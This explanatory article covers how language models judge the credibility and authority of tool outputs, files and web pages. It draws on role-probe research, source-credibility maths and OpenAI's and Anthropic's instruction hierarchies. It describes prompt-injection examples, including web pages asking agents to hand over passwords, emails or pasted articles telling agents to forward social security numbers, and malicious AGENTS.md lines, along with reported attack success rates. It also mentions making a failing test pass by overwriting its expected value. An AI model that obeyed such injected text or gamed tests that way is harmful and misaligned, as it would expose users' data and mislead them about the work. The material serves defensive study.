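# How language models weigh the source and authority of files, tool outputs and other incidental context

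## Evidence and instruction: the two judgments a model makes about surrounding text

Large language models do much of their work on text that their users did not write. A model may read a dozen web pages to answer a question, or source files, comments, error messages and the history of past changes to repair a program. Such text is incidental context, because it reaches the model during a task but is not the request itself. For each piece, the model has to judge how far to believe it and whether whoever wrote it has any right to direct what the model does.

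"Believe" and "obey" are shorthand for behaviour here. A model believes a passage to the degree that reading it shifts the model's answers towards the passage's claims. It obeys a passage when it does something because the passage contains an instruction to do it.

Take a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, whose user asks it to fix a failing test. The test checks a function that reads dates from invoices. Before it changes anything, the agent reads five things:

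- the project's README, a file that introduces the software to newcomers, explains how to run the tests and forbids hand edits to one folder;
- a comment above the function, which reads "reviewed, safe";
- the name of a senior developer on the commit (the saved change) that last touched the function;
- the log of the test run, which shows the date that the test expected and the date that the function returned;
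- a web page, found by a search, on which a stranger proposes a fix.

### How the text reaches the model

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and produces more tokens one at a time. Instructions have no separate channel, so the user's request and a stranger's web page are part of the same sequence.

A program around the model, called the harness, builds that stream. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness includes the user's request in the instructions it prepares for the model. The model then either replies or makes a tool call, which is a request to open a file, run a command or search the web. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the stream as tool output, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model replies to the user.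 OpenAI explains that when the user writes again, the new input also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. A line that the agent read in the README twenty steps ago may therefore still be in its input when it writes the repair.

The harness also controls how much text the model receives. Models can take in only so much text, so the loop needs ways to manage it, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). When a tool output is long, the harness can paste in a shortened version or save the whole output to a file that the agent searches. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that operate a geochemistry simulator, single reports ran to 846,800 characters.

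Special tokens divide the stream into messages, each with a role. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from the product's developer), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. All five items in the example arrive in tool messages, although they come from the project's owners, an unknown commenter, a test program and a stranger on the web. So a role identifies the channel a text came through but not its author. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance, or where a text came from. Claimed provenance is any claim in the text about its own origin, such as the word "reviewed". Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation format. Authenticated provenance depends on a check made outside the text, such as verifying a cryptographic tag that a forger could not produce.

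Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler arrangement of the same parts. Software fetches documents relevant to a question and puts them in the input, and the model answers from them. Developers use it to ground answers in outside evidence, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) point out in *Whose Facts Win?* that it also creates knowledge conflicts, because some of the documents are outdated, ambiguous or false and contradict the others.

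### Belief and authority

The two questions match a distinction philosophers draw between theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority. A speed limit is an example of practical authority. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive binds regardless of its content, so a driver must keep to 55 miles an hour because of who set the limit, even if 55 is not the best number. Many add that a directive pre-empts competing reasons within its scope instead of being weighed against them.

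How strongly a model should believe a passage depends on its content as well as its author, and independent reports of the same claim strengthen that belief. The authority of an instruction depends on its source and what that source has the right to direct. Repetition does not add authority, so an agent has no more duty to comply with a demand posted on a web page by a thousand strangers than with one posted by a single stranger.

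All four combinations of belief and obedience turn up in the example.

The agent should believe what the test log reports but not take instructions from it. The test program produced the log minutes ago by running the code in question, so the agent has good reason to accept that the function returned 29 February where the test expected 1 March. Test programs often end such a log with a hint to rerun with an option that overwrites the expected value. The hint is accurate, but following it would make the test pass while leaving the bug in place, and nobody with authority over the task has asked the agent to overwrite the value.

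The README can count as both evidence and instruction if the user's request includes the words "follow the contribution rules in the README". The user has then given the file some authority, and its ban on hand edits binds the agent as though the user had typed it. That authority covers only the contribution rules, much as a manager's authority over staff covers only their work duties. It doesn't extend to a line in the README about sending the customer database to an outside address. If the user hadn't mentioned the README, the ban would still be good evidence of what the project's owners want, and a sensible agent would respect it for that reason.

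Suppose the user adds, "The bug is in the time-zone code, so change nothing outside that file," but the log contains evidence that the bug is in a different file. The user is probably wrong about the bug but is still entitled to set the limit. The agent should follow the instruction without accepting the diagnosis, and report what the log shows.

The web page may deserve neither trust as evidence nor obedience as an instruction. Its author is unknown, and it includes a request, next to the proposed fix, that AI agents first paste the project's passwords into a form. This request is a prompt injection, which is text that someone without authority places in a model's input in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. The proposed fix might still work, and the agent can run the test to find out.

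An agent that tries the stranger's fix does so because it serves the user's request, and would drop the fix if it did not, even though from the outside the agent seems to be obeying the page. Developers' published rules tell models to treat instructions embedded in files the same way. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows that the difference between being influenced by a text and obeying it matters for security software, some of which looks for attacks by measuring how strongly tool output drove an action. In the paper's harmless test cases, the user's text was the dominant influence in 75.0% of the relevant decisions when the user had supplied the value an action needed, and in 16.7% when the agent had to fetch the value with a tool. The actions were legitimate either way. Similarly, an agent that edits line 212 because that line is identified in the log is heavily influenced by the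 log but still acts on the user's authority.

Someone with authority can delegate it to a tool. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, gives the example of a system that requires the assistant to follow an authenticated permission checker before carrying out a user's request. A document that merely announces an authoritative decision gains no authority from appearing in a tool response.

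Grammar is a poor guide to whether a model should judge a passage as evidence or as an instruction. Philosophers of language use the term "direction of fit" for the difference between a report, which succeeds when it matches the world, and a request, which succeeds when the world comes to match it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that one sentence can do either job, as "You look good today" can be a report or flattery, and worries most about text that has the form of an explanation but serves to win approval. The comment "reviewed, safe" raises the same doubt, because it is phrased as a report but its likeliest effect is to make a reader skip the check, as an instruction would. The commit author's name neither asserts nor requests anything, so it can matter only as a clue to how reliable the code is.

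### How much to believe

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and varied only the source named at the end. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted names. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had gone, because agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students had stopped connecting the content with its source. The main analysis covers only 61 students, but it distinguishes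 taking in what a text states from accepting it.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) build on that separation, arguing more broadly that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, some directed at the source and some at the content. They say a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that both qualities vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of their examples, Joan is normally a trustworthy guide to Japanese prints, but a listener should be more careful if she has a print to sell. Pradhan and Goley (2026) apply the division between source and content to language models in *Trust, but Don't Verify*.

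Probability theory can quantify how much weight a model should give a tool that disagrees with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model alone answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, a tool does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The tool is right and the model wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the model is right and the tool wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool is right in 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, of those, so the model should keep its answer but with less confidence than before.

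With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives the tool's answer a probability of 0.099/0.108, about 92%, so the model should switch to it. The two answers are equally likely when the tool is exactly as reliable as the model. Kawada and Kellis write the rule in logarithms, which makes it easy to extend. A source of reliability *r* contributes log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) in favour of its answer, and a rational receiver adds this to its existing log-odds. Calibrated trust means giving each source exactly this weight.

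When a question has many possible answers, it also matters which wrong answers a source tends to give. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15 = 127 and a calculator that reports 137. Suppose the model on its own gives 127 a probability of 90%, 137 a probability of 9%, and everything else 1%, and the calculator is 80% reliable. If the calculator's errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values, an error is unlikely to match the model's own second choice, so the probability of 137 should rise to about 80%. If the calculator tends to make the same mistake as the model, so that its errors on this sum are always 137, the probability should stay below 30%, even though the calculator is just as reliable. The risk of shared errors is greatest when the tool is another language model, which may well make the same mistakes.

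The calculation can also go wrong when someone is trying to deceive the model. The model should estimate how reliable this particular message is, given its topic and who could have written it. If an attacker can choose which page of a website an agent reads, the agent can't assume that page is 99% likely to be right just because the website is right 99% of the time. This expresses Sperber and colleagues' condition of benevolence as a probability.

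### Why copies add nothing

Suppose a README, a code comment and a web page all state that a function expects dates in Greenwich time. If three people wrote them after examining the code separately, and each is right 70% of the time, their agreement is strong evidence. Starting from even odds, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the statement is true with probability 0.343/0.370, or about 93%. If the comment and the web page were instead copied from the README, the probability is only 70%, because a false statement would have been copied just as reliably as a true one.

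Sperber and colleagues make the same point about societies, where an idea's popularity is a reason to accept it only if people came to it independently, which they often did not. Models are also prone to accepting a claim because it is repeated. Schuster and colleagues reversed a model's preference for credible sources by repeating the less credible claim, and the judge models in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) accepted copied news reports as support.

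Most real cases fall between copying and independence. The stranger, for example, may have read the README and then glanced at the code. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for measurements with normally distributed errors, in which *k* reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half independent reports, and at that correlation any number of reports is worth less than two.

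Shao and colleagues computed exact values for yes-or-no questions. They took three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable, and varied the correlation between them. The last column below converts their weights into the probability that the reports are right, starting from even odds.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
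| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. As the table shows, this rule is exactly right for copies but discards evidence in all other cases. Shao and colleagues gave the instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In all 744 test cases where the reports under one source label were in fact independent, both models followed it almost exactly, and their answers were further from the correct probabilities than without it. To weigh the web page properly, the agent would have to find out whether the stranger had opened the code or only the README.

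## How a model tells who wrote a passage

A model has to tell a stranger's web page from its user's request before it can treat them differently. The harness records where each piece of text came from, but the model has only the token sequence, so it can identify the source only from clues in that sequence that it learned to use in training.

### From the test log to the token sequence

When the coding agent runs the failing invoice test, the harness puts the log in a tool message and passes the conversation through a chat template, a set of formatting rules specific to the model. The template opens the message with a special token and the role's name, adds the log, and closes with another special token.

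Only the template can produce these special tokens, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. If the log contained the characters that spell out such a marker, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would turn them into several ordinary tokens. A tool result therefore can't contain a real message boundary.

In principle this makes it easy to track roles. For any token, the model can look back to the nearest special token and read the role word next to it. Edelman and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs only two layers to do this. But training doesn't force a model to learn that rule, because other rules give the same answer in ordinary conversations. Users tend to write short requests, tools often return structured data, and the system message comes first. Some passages also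 include a statement of their origin, such as "the following is from the user". A model that relied on any of these cues would do well in training and go wrong only when the cue didn't match the tag, for example when a web page contains a sentence that reads like a user's request.

### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a linear probe to find out which cues determine how a model internally represents the source of a passage. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to see what information they carry. Training the probe on real conversations would not show which cue matters, because style and tags almost always agree in them and the probe could be detecting either.

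Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In the resulting 1,250 sequences the wording gives no clue to the role. For each layer they then fitted a probe of the form

P(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h* + *b*ₛ),

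where *h* is the list of activations for one token, *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the values fitted for role *r*, and the sum runs over all the roles. They left out the tag tokens themselves, so the probe had to work from the effect that tags have on the text between them. The probability it gives to "user" is the token's Userness, and there are matching scores for the other roles. They kept a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

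The first experiment used a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning scale, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. Without any tags, the reasoning scored 83%. Ye and colleagues then put the whole conversation inside a single user message, so the tags marked every word as the user's. The reasoning still scored 85%, and its Userness was 2%.

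One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four open-weight models. They scored messages people had written to chatbots, first under user tags and then under tool tags. An agent would receive a user-like command on a web page under tool tags.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
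|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool tags lowered Userness in every model, but only by 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags alone determined Userness, it would have fallen close to zero. Text in the assistant's style also kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% under tool tags.

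Position was the strongest cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation. The prompt scored about 5% on the system scale, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

They also compared the scores with attack outcomes. In 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. Only the text around the command varied. The agent complied in 2% of the trials where the command had the lowest Userness and in 70% of those where it had the highest.

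### Does style outweigh tags?

The probes can't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that for the model "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in its activations. Each probe reads one direction in the activations per role. If style and tags both push along that direction, text in the right style will score high even when the model also represents the tag somewhere else. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues similarly concede that style and tags share a feature only up to "overlapping linear projections".

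There is good evidence that some models keep such a record. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral description in an assistant, a user or a system message, changing only the formatting that marks the role. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also use this difference when asked who had written the message. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, attributed 77% of the assistant messages to itself, so it can use role tags even though it seemed to ignore them in the tomato conversation. The two findings are compatible because a neutral description has no style that could conflict with the tag.

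This experiment only concerns how a model tells its own text from everyone else's. It included no tool messages, and in the models that marked their own text, the user and system versions stayed relatively close together. Models also don't always rely on the role word. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block, the probability that the model, answering without reasoning, would claim its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

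Tags can also change what a model does with a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error in a model's reasoning, copied it word for word into a new message, and asked the model to check the work. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the error 60% of the time when the copy came in a user message and 3% of the time when it came as a calculator's output. When the error appeared only in its own reasoning, the model never rejected it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside role raised the rejection rate significantly, by 23 to 93 points. Some of that rise could come from repetition, since the baseline had no second copy, but repetition can't explain the gap between the user and tool versions. On gpt-oss-20b, which already caught 77% of the errors, no role made a significant difference, though each test had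 only 30 problems.

Models also differ in which cues they favour. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a passage that had either misleading content or misleading formatting around random words. Every model was often wrong in both tests, but some relied more on content and others on formatting. When a tool result contained false cues of both kinds, GPT-5.4 carried out the request embedded in it 96% as often as when the user made the request, and Claude Opus 5 did so 104% as often. The lowest ratio among the six models in that test was 63%. The researchers deliberately used a permissive set-up in which the tools did no filtering of their own.

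A written label can even influence a model more than the real role does. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, varying the delivery but not the wording. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, models followed an operator's policy less often when it was at the start of the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) than when the same text was in a labelled user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model, with or without reasoning. The result reflects how models rank sources as well as how they identify them, so it is weaker evidence about role perception than the probe scores.

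In the four models that Ye and colleagues tested, style outweighs tags overall in the probe scores for user-like and assistant-like text. This isn't a general rule, because tags have clear effects when the style is neutral, and formatting, position and labels can matter as much as style.

### Correlation and cause

The rise in attack success from 2% to 70% is correlated with Userness, but Userness may not have caused it. Ye and colleagues measured Userness before the model had written anything, so the attacks' success can't have affected the scores. But the text around a command might raise its Userness and separately make the model more likely to comply, for example by making the command look like part of the task.

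They addressed part of this worry with a regression that controlled for which role, if any, the surrounding text claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01, so 10 more points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. In a separate experiment, they reworded injected passages to keep the argument but remove the resemblance to the model's reasoning, and the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that wording affects success. To show that it does so by changing the perceived role, researchers would have to alter the activations without changing the text.

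In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adapted the probes to two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Every prompt was a user message containing a trusted task followed by external content. For each model, 2,000 prompts contained an injection and 1,000 were benign, all in the same template so that layout could not distinguish them. The study measured the external content's Systemness, or how much it resembled system text according to the probe. The original measurement was of Userness in a tool result, so this study did not repeat it.

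Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Successful attacks against benign texts | Failed attacks against benign texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Each figure compares one group of attacks with the same 1,000 benign texts. On Qwen, successful attacks outscored benign texts about 82% of the time, and failed attacks did so about 63% of the time. Gupta and Tembey don't report how often successful attacks outscored failed ones, but the gap suggests that the probe tends to score successful attacks as more like system text than failed ones, clearly on Qwen and only slightly on Gemma.

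Even that gap could partly reflect wording. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, which make up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The successful group therefore contains added wording that the failed group lacks. Another measure, how far the model's attention moved from the trusted task to the external content, separated successful attacks from benign texts better, with AUROCs of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

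Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did alter the activations in *Readable Before Actionable*, which studied whether a model represents a command as something to carry out or as material to work on. For example, the same sum might follow "execute this request" or "summarize this note". A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.92, even after the researchers changed how quotation marks were used in a way that would have misled a probe relying on them. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51, pooled over Qwen and a Llama model.

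They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools. In each pair, they replaced one prompt's activation value along the direction that separates commands from material with the other prompt's value. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. A probe can therefore detect the distinction at layers where editing it doesn't affect the choice.

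Editing along the same command-or-material direction had almost no effect when Yu and colleagues tried it on more realistic attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard test of injections against agents, the attacks' success rate stayed near its baseline of 35%. It fell to 21% when they instead used a direction computed from earlier attacks that had succeeded or failed. In a simpler set of controlled tasks, editing along the command-or-material direction did reduce the success rate, from 46% to 26%. These results show that a probe can be accurate without identifying what drives the model's behaviour. They don't refute Ye and colleagues, whose probes measure the effect of role tags rather than phrases like "summarize this note".

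The clearest causal result concerns the model's own messages. In each layer, Li and colleagues identified the eight directions along which the model's activations differ most when the same message appears in the assistant role rather than the user role. They then replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with the user message's values. In all seven set-ups they tested, the model then almost never claimed the message as its own, while the same edit along random directions had much less effect. The edits also changed which part some models played in a guessing game that includes no questions about authorship. An internal record of the source can therefore affect behaviour, at least when it marks whether a message is the model's own. None of these experiments alters how the model distinguishes user messages from tool outputs in the attacks that Ye and colleagues measured.

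These internal measurements all come from open-weight models, since outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. The 2% to 70% result is for gpt-oss-20b alone, and Yu and colleagues used models of at most 9 billion parameters. The evidence here for closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 comes from their behaviour.

### How models learn the wrong cues

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, observed a model picking up such cues during training. Their opening example was a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on data meant to teach it that system messages outrank user messages. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions to either the user message or the system message, where it would have had authority. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was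 in the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so it had been more sensitive to the role before the training. The fine-tuned model seemed to have learned to recognise a suspicious sentence wherever it appeared.

For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message sets a task and the user message is ambiguous. In one example, the system message tells the model to label questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical", because the model should treat the user's text as data and not answer it.

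The model became much better at resisting attacks by learning to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever message they were in, rather than by learning to read the tags. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its responses hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of system prompt extraction attacks from 33% to 96%.

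The retrained model had found another shortcut, which was to treat the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the real task cut its accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, which confirms that distance from the start was responsible. The near-100% system scores of untagged opening text in gpt-oss-20b are consistent with this explanation.

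Wang and colleagues suspect that the tags are a weak signal. Pretraining text contains few of them, and models are already very good at marking the first tokens of any input. More training examples can remove a known shortcut, but another may take its place. Edelman and colleagues saw this happen in a small artificial model, which became more vulnerable to misleading formatting after being trained against misleading content. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B remained vulnerable to misleading formatting after they fine-tuned it against misleading content.

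Wang and colleagues propose strengthening the signal that distinguishes the system message from the user message. A model receives a position number with every token. If the system message ends at position *k*, the user message normally starts at *k* + 1. They start it at *k* + 1 + *d* instead, with *d* set to 256 or 512, and fine-tune the model on the new numbering. With *d* = 512, if the system message ends at position 7, the user message starts at 520. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

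With the original training examples, training with the gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma-2-9b, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were smaller against attacks that try to force a particular answer, from 33% to 37% on Llama and from 37% to 50% on Gemma, and Llama did slightly worse on one other set of attacks. The gap also made both models less dependent on closeness to the start, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by no more than two points. These tests used only system and user messages, so they don't show whether such gaps would help a model distinguish a user's request from a tool's output.

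## When files and tool outputs contain instructions

Even a model that knows exactly which text came from a tool needs a rule for when to follow instructions in that text. In the invoice example, the agent receives tool messages containing a README with a ban on hand edits to one folder and a web page with a request for passwords. It should respect the ban and ignore the request. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have published rules for such cases.

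### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy.

| Level, from highest to lowest | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
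| System | Other rules in the Spec, and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Messages from companies that build applications on the models, and some defaults in the Spec |
| User | Messages from the people using the application, and some defaults in the Spec |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, which even an implied request can override |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, attachments and images |

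To apply the ranking, the model first gathers the instructions in the Spec and in the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the level of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. By default, the model doesn't gather commands from a test log, so it doesn't have to weigh them against the user's request.

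Quoted text has no authority, whoever sent the message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam and pastes the comment in quotes. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a claim, addressed to any language model reading it, that it is definitely not spam. Although this claim appears in a developer message, the model should answer that the comment is spam.

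Someone with authority can give some of that authority to instructions in files, tool outputs or pasted text. In one example, a shop's developer bans free shipping and pastes in a customer's preferences, telling the model to use them only for style. The customer wants every reply to end with a line of thanks and wants any shipping discount they request. The model should refuse free shipping and end its reply with the thanks.

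OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a response to models that take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the chain of command is now part of a section on faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

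The rule that a model must control the side effects of its actions has moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. This change matters for agents that act on what they read. Mowshowitz regrets the move but relays Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

The revision also adds a section on using context, which covers files, tool results and memories of earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary, reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. For example, if a user's old files all use tabs for indentation but the developer's message requires spaces, the model should use spaces, even though the files are good evidence of what the user likes.

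### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ranks the parties Claude deals with, rather than types of message. Claude acts on behalf of its principals, who are Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and users. It generally trusts them in that order, though the order is not strict. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs" rather than principals. Claude should treat any instructions in them as information to consider when deciding how to serve its principals.

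The constitution applies the same idea to approvals. If another AI agent that lacks the authority to approve an action says that someone has approved it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval. The report may be false, so Claude can check it before doing anything hard to undo.

Anthropic asks Claude to be more suspicious of requests to relax its usual limits than of requests to be more careful. A model that wrongly drops a safeguard may do serious harm, while one that is needlessly cautious is usually just less useful.

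This asymmetry concerns operators and users, and extending it to tool outputs would be risky. An attacker can sabotage a task by demanding caution, for example with a code comment that tells agents not to run the tests. *IH-Benchmark* includes injected instructions of this kind, which try to stop a model from making a tool call its task requires. Models resisted them only 63.9% of the time.

### Ranking and judgement

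Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. But neither company wants its model to obey a stray command on a web page.

A ranking by source is predictable, and testers can score a model against it because the ranking determines the right answer. It also protects the model from clever arguments, since anyone who wrote a convincing enough argument could manipulate a model that judged each one on its merits. OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-level text affect how they interpret higher-level principles, whether the text gives an order, warns that thousands will die, or offers an ingenious reading of its Model Spec.

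But the model has to classify a passage before it can rank it. The order of levels doesn't help it determine whether a paragraph in the user's message is the user's own or comes from an article, or whether "fix the failing test" authorises the agent to follow the README. It also puts the README, the test log and the stranger's web page together at the bottom, although they should be treated very differently.

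OpenAI relies on the model's judgement to fill these gaps. When a tool output contains instructions, the model should ignore any that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow any that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that settles conflicts and also guides agents when they have to fill in unspecified details.

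So the practical difference is smaller than the contrast between rules and character suggests. OpenAI's ranking settles the clear cases, but its models need judgement for the rest, much as Claude does. Judgement is harder to specify than a ranking. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

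### An email that contains orders

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and a message from the landlord reads, "Send me the signed lease by Friday and copy in your accountant." The landlord is giving the order to the user. The summary should mention the lease and the deadline, because the user will want to know about them, but the agent should not send anything. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not directly follow instructions in an email like this, but should take into account that the email contains them.

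The boundary is harder to find when the user pastes the text into a request. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks for help with an email about productivity tips and pastes in an article without quotation marks. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. Read literally, the line has the user's authority because it is unquoted text in a user message.

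OpenAI wants the model to identify where the pasted passage begins and ends, and to treat it as though the user had quoted it. The model should draft the email, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. Checking with the user matters most when they may not have noticed the line, as in a long message, or when the action would be irreversible.

An email can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. KIberblick describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. The user has already authorised the payments, so a ban on following embedded instructions would not stop a fraud if the agent believed the new account number on a forged bill.

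The 2025 Spec describes a similar case in which a web page recommends checking eligibility for a tax credit at a URL that includes the user's social security number. Opening the URL would send the number to a stranger. The page's recommendation is only advice, and the model has to judge whether the site is trustworthy and whether it needs the number at all.

### A repository instruction file

A software project's maintainers use AGENTS.md to give coding agents directions, such as how to run the tests or format the code. The agent receives the file as tool output, so by default it has no authority. But OpenAI observes that users can delegate authority implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS.md, README and relevant code comments, even if the user doesn't mention them.

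Suppose the invoice project's AGENTS.md contains three instructions. The first is to use four-space indentation. The agent should comply, since the maintainers clearly intend this and it can do little harm. The second is to reset the database before every test run. That is reasonable in a disposable test environment but could be disastrous if the agent's terminal is connected to real customer records, so the agent should ask if it can't tell which it is using. The third is to post the customer list to an outside address. The agent should ignore this instruction, which has nothing to do with the failing test.

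OpenAI advises models to consider which tool call returned the text and how much the user probably knows about and controls that text. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. Location is only a rough guide, though, because if the user downloaded the repository from a stranger, the stranger also wrote its AGENTS.md.

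Implicit delegation is convenient because nobody has to list which files have authority. It is also vague, which helps an attacker who can change the repository. A malicious instruction about formatting or testing looks much more relevant to the task than one about customer lists.

### "Do what the file says"

When a user explicitly tells the agent to follow a file, it's clear that the user wants the file followed, but the file's authority still has limits. The user can't give the file authority that the user lacks, just as the shop's customer could not use a list of preferences to get free shipping. The delegation also covers only what the user had in mind.

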